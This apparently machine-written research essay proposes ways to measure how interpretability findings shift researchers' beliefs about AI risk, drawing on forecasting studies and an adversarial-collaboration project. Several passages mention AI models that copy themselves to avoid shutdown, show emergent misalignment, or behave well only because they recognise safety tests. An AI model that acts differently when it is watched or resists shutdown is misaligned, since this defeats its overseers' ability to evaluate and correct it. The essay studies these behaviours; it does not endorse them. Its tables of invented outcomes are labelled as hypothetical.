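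Chen and colleagues did better by splitting up the problem. An AI agent read the data and rated how strongly and how broadly it pushed towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combined these ratings with how often the same misbehaviour had emerged in other training runs and how prone the target model already was to it. This scored 0.80 on models stronger than any it had learned from. The team measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may not match what it does in open conversation. Still, emergent misalignment seems to have become partly predictable, so people surveyed today would probably be less surprised than Evans's respondents were, and a survey run now can't replace one that should have been run before the finding.

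An old language model offers a partial substitute. If its training data ends before a finding became public, researchers can ask for its forecast years later without hindsight bias. Wen and colleagues used this method to test GPT-4.1 on ideas published after its training data ended. But the model's forecast would show what someone could have predicted from the literature, which may differ from what researchers believed.

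### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. The 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

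Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give these estimates of the probability of catastrophe:

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so it is unclear which way they moved. The concerned group became less worried, falling from 25% to 20%, a change that evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 against catastrophe would justify.

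Some of that change had causes outside the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to how politicians and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators had begun to take notice. Only one of the six cited a consideration like those under debate, namely how often other species had gone extinct after humans appeared. Nobody tracked a similar group who skipped the discussion, so we can't separate its effect from that of the news.

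The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The participants expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The institute points out that people who expected one question to remove most of their disagreement would already disagree less.

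A particular answer can still change a belief a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a fairly informative question, in which a person starts with a probability of 25%. That probability would fall to 6.2% if an event with a 20% chance happened, and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. This satisfies conservation of expected evidence, because 20% of 6.2 plus 80% of 29.7 is 25.

If eight weeks of argument moved a group's median by five points, we should expect most single interpretability findings to move general views of AI risk by a point or two at most. Beliefs about alignment might move somewhat more, since the risk of catastrophe also depends on other things, like regulation. The concerned group's best cruxes tended to involve alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, so an interpretability finding could be informative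 to one group and irrelevant to the other.

Small changes also seem normal when rival scientists test their theories together. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. The scholars rarely gave up their original theory but often came away with a more nuanced one. One said of people's minds, "They just open them a little wider." These accounts are recollections, with the usual weaknesses of testimony, and none of the scholars had dropped out of a project.

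### A surprise that hardly moved the larger belief

The closest precedent for a study of belief change concerns biology. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the results of a randomised trial of whether access to language models helped novices complete three laboratory tasks related to making a virus. The forecasters also estimated the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, and said how different results from such a trial would change that estimate.

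The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with language models to succeed, but only 5.2% did. Among novices who had only the internet, the forecast was 12% and 6.6% succeeded. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it.

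So in their view, a result about a fifth as large as people expected justified a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 on the larger question. That is reasonable, because the trial tested models from 2025, the question was about 2028, and an outbreak could also start with an accident in a professional laboratory. A researcher who is amazed that Claude plans its rhymes may have equally good reasons to barely change their estimate of how difficult alignment is.

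The forecasters' estimates were also much closer together in the second survey. But by then they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results, so we don't know which brought them together. In the AI risk project, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their views. A study of how a finding affects beliefs should therefore ask people for their views before they hear what their colleagues think.

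### A study of one finding

Suppose a team is about to test whether a new model behaves well because it recognises safety tests. The team will first compare its behaviour in obvious tests and in disguised ones. It will then look for activations that represent being tested, and suppress them to see whether the model starts misbehaving in obvious tests too. Another group could measure how the finding changes beliefs in four steps:

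1. Recruit alignment researchers with different views, and have a believer and a doubter write the questions together so that neither can later call them unfair.
2. Before anyone has results, ask participants for their credence in a claim about each of the three subjects. Ask how likely they think each possible result is, and what their credence would be after it.
3. Randomly assign participants to see the full finding, the same claims and measurements without images, or only the behavioural evidence. Balance the groups so that each contains similar numbers of believers and doubters.
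4. Ask for their credences again at once, and again after six months.

The claims should be specific enough for participants to be wrong about them:

| Subject | Claim |
|---|---|
| How models work inside | The model represents being tested, and this affects whether it misbehaves |
| How hard alignment is | After the usual safety training, the developer's next model will misbehave in more than 1% of disguised tests |
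| How useful interpretability is | Auditors with interpretability tools will find a flaw planted in that model more often than auditors without them |

The second step lets the organisers catch inconsistent answers. A participant might start at 40%, call success and failure equally likely, and expect to move to 60% or 30%. Those average 45%, not 40%, so the participant should revise at least one of these estimates before seeing the result.

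The answers can also be compared with how much participants later change their beliefs. If a participant said that success would move them from 40% to 45%, but they move to 60% after seeing the figures, something in the presentation persuaded them more than they had thought it should. The images may have swayed them more than the evidence justified, or the paper may contain evidence that a short description of the result left out. Comparison with the group that saw no images helps to distinguish these explanations.

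### Two invented outcomes

The numbers in this table are all invented. They show each group's average credence in the claim about how the model works inside, for a finding that changed beliefs and for one that was vivid but did not change them. The team publishes its full paper soon after the second survey.

| What participants saw | Before | Changed beliefs: at once | Changed beliefs: six months | Merely vivid: at once | Merely vivid: six months |
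|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full finding | 40% | 66% | 62% | 58% | 46% |
| No images | 40% | 63% | 61% | 47% | 45% |
| Behavioural evidence only | 40% | 45% | 59% | 45% | 45% |

When the finding changed beliefs, participants who read about the model's internals without images ended up 18 points higher than those who saw only its behaviour. Adding images raised the score by another 3 points. Six months later, the group that had seen only behaviour had caught up, presumably because many of its members had read the published paper.

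When the finding was merely vivid, the evidence from inside the model added 2 points and the images added 11. After six months the effect of the images had almost vanished, and the published paper had no effect on the behavioural group. An interviewer who spoke only to people who saw the full finding, on the day they saw it, would have heard about large changes of mind in both cases.

Some of the images' effect on beliefs might be justified. As Olah and Jermyn argue, an intricate pattern can itself be evidence, and a table of measurements may not show how orderly the pattern is. The organisers could describe the pattern in words and have outside experts judge whether the description leaves out anything relevant.

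Averages can also hide changes. If half the participants rise by 20 points and the other half fall by 20, the average stays at 40% even though everyone has changed their mind. The organisers should also report how far each participant moved. People give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, so the organisers would also need a few participants who saw no evidence, to show how much answers shift without it.

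### Too few researchers

The study could detect a large effect with few people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of D points between two groups, at the usual 5% significance threshold, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × σ² / D²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of individual changes. If σ is 15 points, 11 people per group are enough to detect the 18-point difference in the table, and 30 are enough for the 11-point effect of the images. But detecting a difference of 2 points, which may be all we can expect for beliefs about alignment, would take about 880 people per group. Mechanistic interpretability has only hundreds of researchers in total, and many would not volunteer.

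A single study could show that a finding changed beliefs about how models work, but would probably miss any effect on views about alignment. The organisers could combine results from studies of many findings, which would take years. They could also recruit alignment researchers who don't work on interpretability, or ask about an alignment claim so closely related to the finding that a larger change in belief would be reasonable. Beliefs about a very specific claim are easier to change, but measuring them reveals less about views on alignment as a whole.

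### Leaks and answers for show

Alignment researchers talk to each other, so some would hear the result before the first survey, as at least one respondent to Turner's questionnaire did. The organisers could ask participants what they have heard and analyse the uninformed ones separately, though these people may differ from better-connected researchers in other ways.

Publication is a bigger problem for the six-month survey, because once everyone can read the full finding, the randomly assigned groups no longer differ in their access to it. Participants' views may also shift for unrelated reasons, such as the responses to AI from politicians and the public during the AI risk project. The immediate comparison is much better evidence of how the finding affected beliefs, and the later survey mainly shows whether the change lasted. Asking about a few unrelated claims would help reveal a general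 shift in mood.

Repeating a question straight after participants read new evidence suggests that their answer should have changed, and some will change it to look open-minded. Others will stick to the change they predicted to look consistent. Anonymous answers should reduce both temptations. Comparing the three groups also removes much of the effect of repeating the question, since all of them answer it again. The organisers could ask only a random half of the participants to write down how they plan to change their beliefs, to test whether doing so influences the actual change.

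They could also pay for accuracy, using a scoring rule such as the Brier score that rewards honest probabilities. This works for the claims about the next model and the auditors, which someone can eventually check. It works less well for the claim about the model's internals, because specialists may never agree on whether that claim was true.

### Concepts nobody has thought of

No list of claims could have included the idea that Othello-GPT labels discs "mine" and "theirs". The survey should therefore ask participants to list every explanation they consider plausible, with a probability for each and for "something else". After they see the finding, they can write a new list. Coders who don't know which group wrote a list, or whether it was written before or after the finding was shown, can then count the new explanations.

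Participants may repeat a phrase from the paper without understanding it, so the organisers should also ask them to predict the result of an experiment that the paper doesn't mention. In the Othello case, the organisers could describe a new edit to the network's activations and ask which moves the network would then predict. Someone who has understood "mine" and "theirs" should get this right more often than someone who has only learned the words.
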